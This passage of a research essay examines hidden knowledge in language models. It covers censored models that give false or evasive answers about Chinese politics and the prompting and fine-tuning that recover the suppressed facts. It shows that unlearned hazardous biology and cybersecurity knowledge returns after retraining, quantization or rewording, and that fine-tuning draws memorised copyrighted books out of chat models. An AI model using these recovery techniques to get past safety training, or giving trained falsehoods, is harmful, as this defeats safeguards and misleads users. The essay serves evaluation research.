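The researchers also tried the two techniques that need no access to a model's weights on three much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 stated 15% of the facts in an average answer by default, 62% without the chat format and 74% with few-shot prompting. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5-397B were 25%, 53% and 45%. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 25% to about 61% with either technique.

By default, DeepSeek-R1 appeared to know a third as much about these subjects as the far smaller Qwen3-32B, but with few-shot prompting the two scored almost the same. The default ranking largely reflected how heavily each model was censored.

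When DeepSeek-R1 continued the document about a censored AI, it often invented further examples, each with a question, an official answer and an unbiased answer. Its questions closely resembled those in the test. The model had evidently learned which subjects are censored as well as facts about them.

### Can the models recognise their own false answers?

A model that can sort its false answers from its true ones must have some information about the difference. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own default answers, told it that another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They left out answers that were hard to label as truthful or untruthful.

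Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share sorted correctly in each group, was 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini reached 92% on the same answers. The 8B model reached 83% on its own answers, and GPT-4.1 mini reached 96% on those.

Both groups of answers were about censored subjects, so the models could not have separated them just by noticing a sensitive topic. They could still have reacted to the tone of an official statement, especially as the question also asked about bias and evasion. A model can recognise propaganda without knowing the fact being concealed, so I put more weight on the facts the models stated.

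How the researchers asked made a large difference. When they asked the 8B model directly whether its last answer had contained inaccuracies, it replied yes after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. Using these replies to detect untruthful answers would have been less accurate than guessing at random.

### Why a trained falsehood is harder to detect than a refusal

For Fable 5, adding the refusal rate to the score gave an upper bound on what the model knew. DeepSeek-R1 refused 16% of the time and stated 15% of the facts, so the same sum is about 31%, but few-shot prompting got it to state 74%. The sum is too low because it counts every wrong or incomplete answer as ignorance, and DeepSeek-R1 gave such answers about most of the facts it knew but didn't state.

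Removing refusals from the 8B model cut its refusal rate from 18% to 1%, but the share of answers with a contradiction rose from 45% to 58%. Some of the former refusals had probably turned into false answers.

Omitted facts can be even harder to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. But 11.1% of the valid answers contained none of the topic's keywords, though those words had appeared in the model's reasoning.

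Graders can look for answers that avoid the question if they know what to expect. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists "official narrative enforcement" as one way to do this, with signs such as praise for leaders' achievements or a claim that the question is misinformation. This works for Chinese politics because the official account is well known. If a developer trained a model to give wrong answers about chemistry, graders might have no familiar account to recognise, and the answers would look like ordinary mistakes.

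### Did later training cause the falsehoods?

Knowledge counts as suppressed only if post-training taught the model not to state it, and a small study complicates the claim that this happened to Qwen3. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which was released without post-training. For each of 31 politically sensitive facts, the study compared the probability the model gave to a true statement with the probabilities it gave to false, government-friendly ones.

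The true statement won for only 14 of the 31 facts, including eight of the nine neutrally worded ones but only one of the five most provocative. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it as the wording gets harsher. However, the facts changed along with the wording, so a model could know a neutral fact and not the provocative one on the same topic. For Tiananmen, the neutral statement is that the government sent troops against protesters, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre.

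The result still suggests that some of the falsehoods came from pretraining, perhaps because the data contained both the official account and the true one. If so, some of Qwen3's false answers are recall failures that no one trained into the assistant, although the true facts are in the weights either way.

### Were the remaining facts absent or better hidden?

An occasional correct answer is evidence only for the facts in that answer, and no technique brought out all the facts.

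Casademunt and colleagues give totals for each technique, but not which facts stayed missing or wrong under all of them. The share of such facts can't be larger than the share missed by the best single technique, so across ten answers it is at most 14% for Qwen3-32B, 27% for the 8B model, 8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20% for Qwen3.5-397B.

Some of these facts are probably in the weights too. If a model states a fact in three answers and contradicts it in four, the fact counts as contradicted, although the three correct answers suggest that the model stores it. A model may also leave out a fact because the question doesn't call for it. For example, a good explanation of why the police detained Liu Xiaobo doesn't need to mention Charter 77. Ten answers are a small sample, since a fact with a 10% chance of appearing in each answer will be missing from all ten about 35% of the time.

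The number of facts recovered from the 8B model depended heavily on the technique. Few-shot prompting brought out half of the facts, and honesty fine-tuning brought out at least another 23% of the total. Someone who had tried only few-shot prompting might have concluded that the model didn't know the other half.

Qwen3-32B probably doesn't know some of the other facts. The researchers chose the questions with the lowest scores, so they will have included some that the model gets wrong through ordinary ignorance. The 8B model may have learned less, and the researchers could not tell whether its lower scores came from weaker abilities or stronger censorship.

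With few-shot prompting, Qwen3-32B still contradicted 8% of the facts about China across ten answers. Asking the same models equally obscure questions about a country whose politics they don't censor could help show whether such errors come from ignorance or censorship. If Qwen3-32B contradicted about as many facts about Polish politics in the 1980s, for example, ordinary ignorance would explain most of its remaining errors about China, but if it contradicted far fewer, some of the Chinese facts would probably still be hidden.

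## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

Censorship training teaches a model to say something other than what it knows, so it is no great surprise when the facts turn out to be in the weights. Unlearning has a more ambitious aim. It is training, or some other intervention, that tries to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge, such as dangerous biology or the details of a private person's life. Developers would like this to work because users can often get round a refusal, but nobody can extract a fact that the model no longer has. (Developers can also filter such facts out of the pretraining data, but for a finished model that would mean starting again.)

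The usual evidence that unlearning worked is a low score on questions about the targeted material. A model that got 55% of WMDP's hazardous questions right might get about 25% after unlearning, the same as guessing, while its scores on other subjects barely change. A model that never learned the material would score similarly, but when researchers examined unlearned models more closely, they usually found most of the knowledge still there.

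### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which is −log p for the text it should predict. *Gradient difference* raises the loss on the text to forget and lowers it on text to retain, by minimising

loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss),

where α sets how much the retained text counts. With α at zero only the first term remains, and researchers call the method gradient ascent. Because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, training can always reduce the total by making the forget text even less likely, and it can wreck the model along the way. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this damage in Llama-3.1-8B. After gradient ascent, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose by a factor of about 10^72 on hazardous text. It also rose about a thousandfold on ordinary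 encyclopedia articles.

*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets the model's activations instead of its words. Training adjusts a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations pushed towards a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information about a hazardous question.

The third method is to train the model on wrong answers. For example, one question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The training text contains sentences giving each of the three wrong years. This resembles what happened to the censored models, except that the model learns several false answers instead of one official account.

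### A score near chance with no weight changed

A low score after any of these methods could mean that training destroyed the facts or that it blocked access to them. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered a model's WMDP score without any training, so their method can only block access.

They first sort the texts to forget into clusters by topic and record the model's average activations on each cluster. When a question arrives, a small separate model compares it with the clusters. If the question resembles none of them, the main model answers normally. If it does resemble one, the system steers the activations h at one layer away from that cluster's direction v:

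h′ = (h − s × v) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − s × v‖.

Here s is the strength of the steering, and the fraction restores h to its original length, so only its direction changes.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, this cut accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.10% to 26.47%, and on MMLU from 58.90% to 58.05%. Every weight stayed the same, so the model still stored as much about cybersecurity as before. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights, or who deletes the stored directions, gets the original model back. They designed the method for models that a company serves online.

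The steered models also passed a stricter test on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on biographies of invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. With 1% of the material to forget, it found no significant difference for either of the smaller Llama models (p = 0.77 and 0.92, where anything above 0.05 is a pass). With 5% to forget, the method failed. When Turani and colleagues used the same gate to add an instruction to refuse, the method failed even at 1% (p = 0.003), because refusing left the probability of the right answer largely unchanged. So a model can match one that never learned the facts, in both its score and its probabilities, and still have all of them in its weights.

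### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that does not depend on scores. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned this from its training text. If unlearning really removes the founding date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

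I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U the unlearning process, Y the answer and I mutual information. They apply this only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as a choice between two neighbouring years.

If a model meets this definition, no prompt can beat guessing, by the theorem of Zhao and colleagues.

Training on wrong answers seems unable to meet this demanding definition, even in principle. The training text names every option except the right one, so the weights can retain a trace of which option was missing. Someone who knew the method could then pick the option the model rated lowest. Turani and colleagues found a similar clue on TOFU. Before unlearning, five standard tests of whether a model has seen a given text identified the material to be forgotten almost perfectly. With the steering on, four of them scored about 0.25 on a scale where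 0.5 is chance, so reversing their verdicts would raise the score to about 0.75.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, then split the facts at random into two groups, T and V. They retrained the model on T and tested it on V.

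Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, because the facts are unrelated. But if unlearning hid all the facts by a shared mechanism, retraining the model to state some of them may switch that mechanism off for the rest. If the model then answers questions on V correctly more often than it would by guessing, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used four sets of questions:

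- *Years* asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- *MMLU* covers academic subjects, which they sorted into ten groups with little overlap. Four groups served as T, one as V and the other five as material to retain.
- *WMDP-Deduped* consists of the 785 questions left from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
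- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so they first taught them by fine-tuning.

In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed only by blocking one format. The main results use each method at a strength that lowered accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%.

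RMU and gradient difference both cut accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers cut it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three sets of facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger measure this with a *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too accounts for any gains that come from practice with the test's format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on each of the three sets.

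Even when the researchers strengthened RMU on Years until accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%, which makes a model useless, retraining still brought back many of the forgotten dates. They also tested a model trained with a method that others had designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, they got as much accuracy from fine-tuning this model as from fine-tuning the original.

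### What the 88% becomes without the guesses

The recovery rate is flawed because it gives credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. A model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing, so its recovery rate is 25/60, or 42%, although it has recovered nothing.

To correct for this, subtract the guessing score g from both accuracies. If the original model scores o after retraining and the recovery rate is r, the unlearned model scores r × o, and the corrected rate is

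(r × o − g) / (o − g).

The result depends on the original model's score. The table shows the result for three possible scores at a recovery rate of 88%.

| Original model's accuracy | Recovery rate of a model that knows nothing | An 88% recovery rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63% | 68% |
| 60% | 42% | 79% |
| 80% | 31% | 83% |

Even at an original accuracy of 40%, about two thirds of the knowledge came back, and the lowest recovery rate Deeb and Roger found on pretrained facts was 88%. Their conclusion that most of the information was hidden still holds after the correction, but unlearning may have removed more than 12% of it.

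The corrected figure is also imprecise. Each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, which alone would allow anything from about 64% to 95% if the original score were exactly 60%. The right value of g is uncertain too, because a model that has lost the date of an event may still know enough history to rule out one or two options. If that raised g by ten points on Years, the 79% in the middle row would fall to 71%.

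### Facts that fine-tuning had added

Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%.

Guessing accounts for most of that 35%. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had lost all of them would still have a recovery rate of about 25% to 32%. A rate below 35% is therefore little evidence that the model still knew any birthdays.

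Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the birthdays were in the weights all along, in a form that retraining can't reach. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers, which kept the birthdays in place, and used gradient difference on the second half to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. So retraining can uncover birthdays that are certainly in the weights, even when unlearning has hidden only certain people's.

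The two methods probably did erase most of what fine-tuning had added. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Facts from pretraining may have changed the model more deeply, since they often appear many times in the training data, in different contexts.

This matters for benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts by fine-tuning and then test whether a method can remove them. A method can pass such a test and still leave pretrained knowledge of biology or cybersecurity almost intact. But the evidence comes from a single set of birthdays, and the result was sensitive to small changes in the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. The result changed after Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates.

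### Other routes back to the facts

Several other studies from 2024 brought back unlearned knowledge using methods that were even less likely to have taught it to the models anew. In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on ordinary public text about related subjects, and the models again produced content they had supposedly forgotten.

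Doshi and Stickland (2024, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*) found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, or simply rewording the question, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Accuracy can only rise that much if it starts below 10%, and guessing on a four-option test would give about 25%. On such a test, a good part of the rise would come from the model choosing an option at all, which it had stopped doing. They also found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. This is stronger evidence that the facts survived, because the unrelated data could not have supplied the answers.

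Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and Turani and colleagues cite work in which this step alone brought forgotten content back. Unlearning tends to shift each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the shift. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so it is hard to explain their return unless the model still held them. Researchers have also tested unlearned models with jailbreaks and in other languages.

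### Recovered knowledge or a repaired model?

If an unlearning method damaged the model as a whole, retraining may raise the score by repairing that damage. A higher score after retraining therefore does not always mean that unlearning had hidden the tested facts in particular.

In work from September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four models and tracked both hazardous knowledge and general ability. They then gave 11 of the resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B a short, fixed amount of further training on 50 documents from the text it was meant to forget. The table shows accuracy before and after that training. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.8% on WMDP's biology questions, 44.2% on its cybersecurity questions and 65.7% on general questions from MMLU.

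| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU (a variant) | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 26.6% → 24.4% | 24.0% → 25.7% |
| RSV (changed almost nothing) | 70.5% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 43.7% | 65.7% → 66.4% |

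The unlearning method RMU gives the clearest result. Scores on questions about hazardous knowledge returned almost exactly to their original values while general accuracy stayed flat, so a repair of the model's general ability can't explain the gain.

It is harder here than in Deeb and Roger's design to rule out that the model learned answers from the training, because the 50 documents came from the text it was supposed to forget and may contain some of them. But it can't have learned much this way. The test has 3,260 questions, far more than 50 documents are likely to cover. The RSV version, which had not forgotten anything, also gained nothing from the same training, even though it had room to improve: it still got about 30% of the biology questions and more than half of the cybersecurity questions wrong.

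The gradient ascent and gradient difference models did not recover with extra training, but both were so badly damaged that we can't tell from their scores which hazardous facts are left. Both scored close to chance on general questions, where the original model had scored 65.7%. Before the extra training, they also got exactly the same number of biology questions right (314 of 1,273) and the same number of cybersecurity questions (528 of 1,987), as we would expect from two broken models that always choose the same letter.

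On Zephyr-7B, a reader could make the opposite mistake and conclude from the gains after extra training that both RMU and gradient ascent had hidden the hazardous facts, and that gradient ascent had hidden them somewhat better. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, RMU had lowered accuracy to about 26%, and the extra training raised it by 27.8 points, almost to the original 55%. Accuracy after gradient ascent was also near chance, and the same training raised it by 16.5 points.

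However, gradient ascent had cut Zephyr's general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%. A model this impaired does badly on questions about any subject, even if it retains the relevant knowledge, so its hazardous score could hardly rise until training had restored some of its ability to read a question and choose an option. Much of the 16.5-point gain is therefore better described as recovery of general ability. Some hazardous facts must still have survived, since 50 documents could hardly have taught so many answers, but the gain is not evidence that gradient ascent had targeted those facts specifically. Part of the gain may also come from general knowledge, which can help a recovered model eliminate bad options.

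Evaluators can easily address this problem by reporting accuracy on general questions for the original, unlearned and retrained models. They can then see whether this accuracy rises together with accuracy on the unlearned material.

Looking at the weights does not settle the matter either. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive the loss on hazardous text was to each weight, and how much unlearning had changed that sensitivity. Across the 11 versions of Llama, a larger change went with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65), although we might expect less recovery if a large change meant that a method had reached the stored facts. I would not make much of the correlation, because it depends heavily on three versions that unlearning had barely changed and that therefore had nothing to recover. Among the five versions that unlearning had altered without breaking them, the one with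 the largest change recovered the least, because it had forgotten the least. As Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, this kind of measurement can show that unlearning changed something, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the comparison, nearly all the methods failed to lower the score at the settings used. The model's biology accuracy was 81.5% before RMU and 83.0% after.

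### Can unlearning withstand retraining?

If one shared mechanism hides all the facts, retraining on a few of them will expose the rest. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model hide facts through several mechanisms instead. They divide the facts into groups A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to retain B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage forces the model to treat A differently from the other groups, so whatever suppresses A should survive when someone retrains the model on C.

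Layering worked in only one direction when the underlying method was RMU and the model was Zephyr-7B. Retraining on WMDP questions from C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26%, about chance, after the layered version. Retraining on A gave 50% accuracy on C after the layered version, compared with 45% after ordinary RMU, so C, the last group, had no protection. Qian and colleagues also layered SimNPO, a gradient-based method, which gave some protection in both directions, though accuracy after retraining was still about 40% or higher.

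Some of the facts in A may have survived despite the 26% score. Retraining on plain text about C, instead of multiple-choice questions, brought accuracy on A to 36%, and plain text about both B and C brought it to 47%. The model could have learned some of these answers from the retraining text, because a text about one group may mention facts from another. The dates in Years are better evidence, since learning one date helps little with another. On Years, multiple-choice questions from C left accuracy on A at 29%, but questions from B and C together raised it to 43%. With ordinary RMU, accuracy reached 62% in the same test. Layering therefore made the dates harder to recover, but at least some of them were still in the weights.

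Another proposal is to add a little random noise during unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou tested eight noisy variants of the methods in their study and found that the noise did not materially change the accuracy scores or the pattern of changes inside the models. They report retraining results only for the versions without noise, so the study doesn't show whether noise makes hidden facts harder to bring back.

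Layered unlearning also shows a limit of the retraining test. Someone who had retrained the layered model only on questions from C would have wrongly concluded that the dates in A were gone. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A high recovery rate is good evidence that knowledge survived, provided that the model's general ability did not also rise, but a low rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed.

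## Can fine-tuning bring back books that a model will not recite?

After Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the facts it had unlearned, it could answer questions about the others again. Fine-tuning can similarly bring back passages from books. Chat models normally refuse to recite long passages from copyrighted novels, but after researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the work of one novelist, it wrote out hundreds of consecutive words from novels by other writers.

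Long passages are unusually good evidence of hidden memory because no model could produce 400 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* by guessing.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They were addressing a legal question, because AI companies facing copyright claims had said their models do not store copies of books. The experiment also measures how much text a model can store without reciting it.

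### From plot summary to prose

The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o describe each one in about half as many words. The descriptions kept the characters' names and the order of events. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to produce the original excerpt from a prompt containing the description, a word count and the author's name.

To test a model, the researchers gave it the same kind of prompt for books they had left out of the fine-tuning, and sampled 100 answers for each excerpt. The prompt contained none of the book's text except phrases that the description happened to repeat.

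The within-author experiments covered 30 books by 15 authors. Before testing a model on a book, they trained it on the author's other books. The cross-author experiments trained models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors.

### The coverage score

Liu and colleagues scored each book with a measure called *bmc@5*, short for book memorization coverage. It is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words, and it takes three steps to compute:

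1. Compare each answer with the entire book, ignoring punctuation, and find every run of five or more consecutive words that appears in both.
2. Remove any part of a run that repeats five or more consecutive words from the prompt. If fewer than five words in a row remain, discard them.
3. Mark the remaining words as covered in the book. After doing this for every answer to every excerpt, divide the number of covered words by the length of the book.

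Suppose a book consists of these 20 words: "The old ferry left the harbour at dawn, and Marta watched the gulls circle above the empty pier until noon." One answer contains "the old ferry left the harbour", which covers words 1 to 6. Another contains "left the harbour at dawn", which covers words 4 to 8. A third contains "Marta watched the gulls", but four words are too few to count. A fourth contains "gulls circle above the empty pier", but the prompt already included "circle above the empty pier", so only "gulls" remains, which is also too short to count. Words 1 to 8 are therefore covered, and the score is 8/20, or 40%, although no answer reproduced more than six words in a row.

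### Before and after fine-tuning

The released GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36% over the 81 books, and its longest run was 26 words. The researchers did not repeat this full baseline for the other two models because of the cost, but a preliminary experiment showed the same behaviour. After fine-tuning, coverage averaged 48.54% over the three models in the cross-author experiments and 35.24% in the within-author experiments. The paper's summary gives the maximum as 85–90% of a book, but the highest single score was 91.9%, for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

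The table shows GPT-4o's results on five of the cross-author books. A run here is a stretch of matching words within one answer.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 13 words | 354 words |
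| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 words | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |

Training on Murakami worked better than training on the test book's own author, but the two results come from different sets of test books. The cross-author set includes bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and the models tended to reproduce more of a book if it was popular. Across the test books, the rank correlation between coverage and the number of ratings on Goodreads, a readers' website, was 0.70.

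Gemini's scores are probably too low for some books. Google's output filter often returned an empty reply along with the name of the book the blocked text came from, so the scores left out passages the model had reproduced. As with Claude Fable 5's medical answers, something besides the model's training also held answers back.

### Did the training supply the text?

Fine-tuning a model on Murakami's novels can't teach it several hundred consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, because the novels don't contain them. The model must have stored them during its earlier training. That training probably included the book, since 80 of the 81 test books appear in at least one of two large pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis.

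The descriptions did not supply the text either. On average, they contained about 20% of an excerpt's content words and 57% of its names. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between four measures of overlap between description and excerpt and the longest run of text a model reproduced (all between −0.09 and 0.09).

Training on other authors' books worked about as well as training on Murakami's novels. The researchers chose five other pairs of training author and test author at random and compared the results with those of the Murakami-trained models on the same books. Coverage differed by only 3% on average. The longest runs varied more, which is expected because a single lucky answer can determine the longest run.

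Two further experiments changed the training text more drastically. One trained the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, and the other on 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training, under the name of an invented author. Both used the same task and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while the synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

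The synthetic stories show that practice at expanding summaries is not enough to bring back the books. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training text must overlap with what the model saw in pretraining, as Woolf's widely copied novels almost certainly do. On this view, fine-tuning on familiar text restores the model's access to text it has already stored.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Woolf's novels differ from the synthetic stories in style as well as familiarity. Training on machine-written prose may lead a model to write in that style, making it less likely to reproduce Atwood's sentences. Training on novels that people wrote but never published would separate the two explanations. The comparison also uses only one test book.

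### The same model at three stages

Llama-3.1-405B allows a more direct check because Meta released versions from before and after post-training. Liu and colleagues measured coverage of the same books in the base model, the instruction-tuned model (which Meta had trained to follow users' requests), and the instruction-tuned model after further training on Murakami.

The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with up to 2,680 words of continuous text. Instruction tuning cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern also held for two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was entirely in English.

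Outsiders can measure what Llama knew before post-training, whereas they have to infer it for GPT-4o. The Llama result fits the definition of suppressed knowledge well, because instruction tuning greatly reduced the model's tendency to reproduce the books but left much of the text in the weights. Fine-tuning did not restore everything the base model could produce, either because instruction tuning had erased some of the text or because this particular fine-tuning did not bring it all out.

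### How much of the coverage is memory?

Despite a coverage score of 48.54%, the models can't recite half of an average book, because most of the matching runs are short. In the cross-author experiments, 76.6% of covered words lie in runs of five to nine words, 11.7% in runs of 10 to 19, 6.1% in runs of 20 to 49 and 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. Runs of at least 50 words therefore cover roughly 3% of the text (5.6% of 48.54%), compared with about 0.6% in the within-author experiments.

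A writer can match five words of a novel by accident, especially a phrase such as "I don't know what to". Liu and colleagues used two controls to estimate how often this happens. They scored 30 of the books against unrelated books, which gave an average coverage of 0.90%. They also scored the same 30 books against what the fine-tuned models had written for the unrelated books, which gave 11.10%.

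The second figure is a better estimate of chance because the models wrote 100 answers per excerpt. That is about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so even an unlikely phrase has many chances to appear.

The released GPT-4o averaged 7.0% on the same 30 books, below this chance level, even though its prompts described the right plots. Its style helps explain why. Gaiman opens *Coraline* by saying plainly that the house was very old, while GPT-4o's version has "an old house that wears its history like a cloak". A model fine-tuned to write like a novelist will match more short phrases in any novel, including ones it has never seen, so some of the rise from 7% comes from the change in style.

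Even 11.10% may be too low an estimate of chance, because the models were describing different events from those in the book they were scored against. Two people who both describe Coraline finding a door will share more phrases than two people describing different events. In the table, GPT-4o's coverage of *Human Acts* rose from 6.3% to 25.4%, while its longest run grew by only two words. It covered 43% of *The Love Hypothesis* without matching more than 17 words in a row. These scores could reflect patchy memory or many short matches between two accounts of the same scenes.

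A novel published after the models' training data ended would help to settle this, because the models could not have memorised it. Their coverage of it would show how much coverage a good description and a novelist's style can produce alone. All 81 test books were published before the training data ended.

Liu and colleagues also found that the three models tended to reproduce the same books most (correlations of at least 0.90), and even the same words. They attribute this to shared training data. That is a likely cause, but some books also contain more stock phrases than others, and any model would match those books more often.

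These doubts don't apply to the long runs. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The headline is fair for these books, though the score combines pieces from many answers, so someone without a copy of the book would struggle to tell which pieces were genuine.

### Measuring memory without sampling

Researchers who have a model's weights can measure memorised text without having the model generate any text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

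They split a 100-token passage in half and measure how likely the model is, given the first 50 tokens, to continue with exactly the next 50. To do this, they run the real passage through the model once and read off the probability it gives each token in the second half, given everything before it. The product of these 50 probabilities, p, is the chance that the model would produce the second half word for word. (They assume that the model picks each token from its 40 most likely candidates, so p is zero if a correct token is not among them.) They repeat the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book, which yields about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

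Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if p is at least 0.1%. This is a demanding threshold because p is a product of 50 probabilities, which shrinks quickly. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be about 0.5%. At 50% per token, it would be less than one in a trillion. To reach 0.1%, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which it almost never does over a long stretch of prose it hasn't memorised.

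Reading the probabilities also avoids sampling error, because one pass gives the exact chance that the model will produce a passage, even if the passage would rarely appear in samples. That chance determines how many attempts a user would need to extract the text. One of the first Llama models gave a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of about 35%, so a user would need about three attempts on average to get it.

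However, a low probability does not show that the model lacks the text. The method measures only the probability of one exact continuation after one opening. A different cue might work better, and a passage with one word changed does not count.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Without random sampling, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from only the first few words.

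This agrees better with Liu and colleagues' results than the headlines suggest. Fifty tokens are about 35 to 40 English words, and runs of that length were also rare in most of the books Liu and colleagues tested and very common in a few. The two studies complement each other. Cooper and colleagues looked only at models that continue a text, without the training that turns them into chatbots. Their method measures what a model has stored, while the fine-tuning experiments show that a chat model can store text without producing it.

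### How far the comparison with facts goes

Memorised books resemble facts in that a model stores both in its weights and is more likely to have stored what appeared often in its training data. Whether it produces them also depends on the prompt. Of the distinct runs longer than 20 words that the fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the prompt described. These passages tended to resemble the description in meaning, and one passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. The model seems to find text by association, so a prompt can bring out a related passage instead of the one it describes.

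A memorised passage has a fixed wording, though, and each word helps the model predict the next. People can ask for a fact in many ways, most of them unlike anything in the training text. A model might recite the sentence in *Coraline* that names the terriers Hamish, Andrew and Jock, yet fail to say which book has a terrier called Jock. It could also have learned the plot of a novel without being able to recite a line of it. Recitation therefore shows that the text is in the weights, but not that the model can use the information in it. Researchers have to test for hidden factual knowledge separately, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

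The size of the gain doesn't carry over to factual questions either. The released GPT-4o's 7.36% came from a prompt that asked for an excerpt in an author's style, and the model wrote a new excerpt rather than trying to recite the book. A factual question already asks for the stored answer, so fine-tuning has much less to change unless post-training has taught the model to withhold that answer.

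## Which cues bring back facts that a plain question misses?

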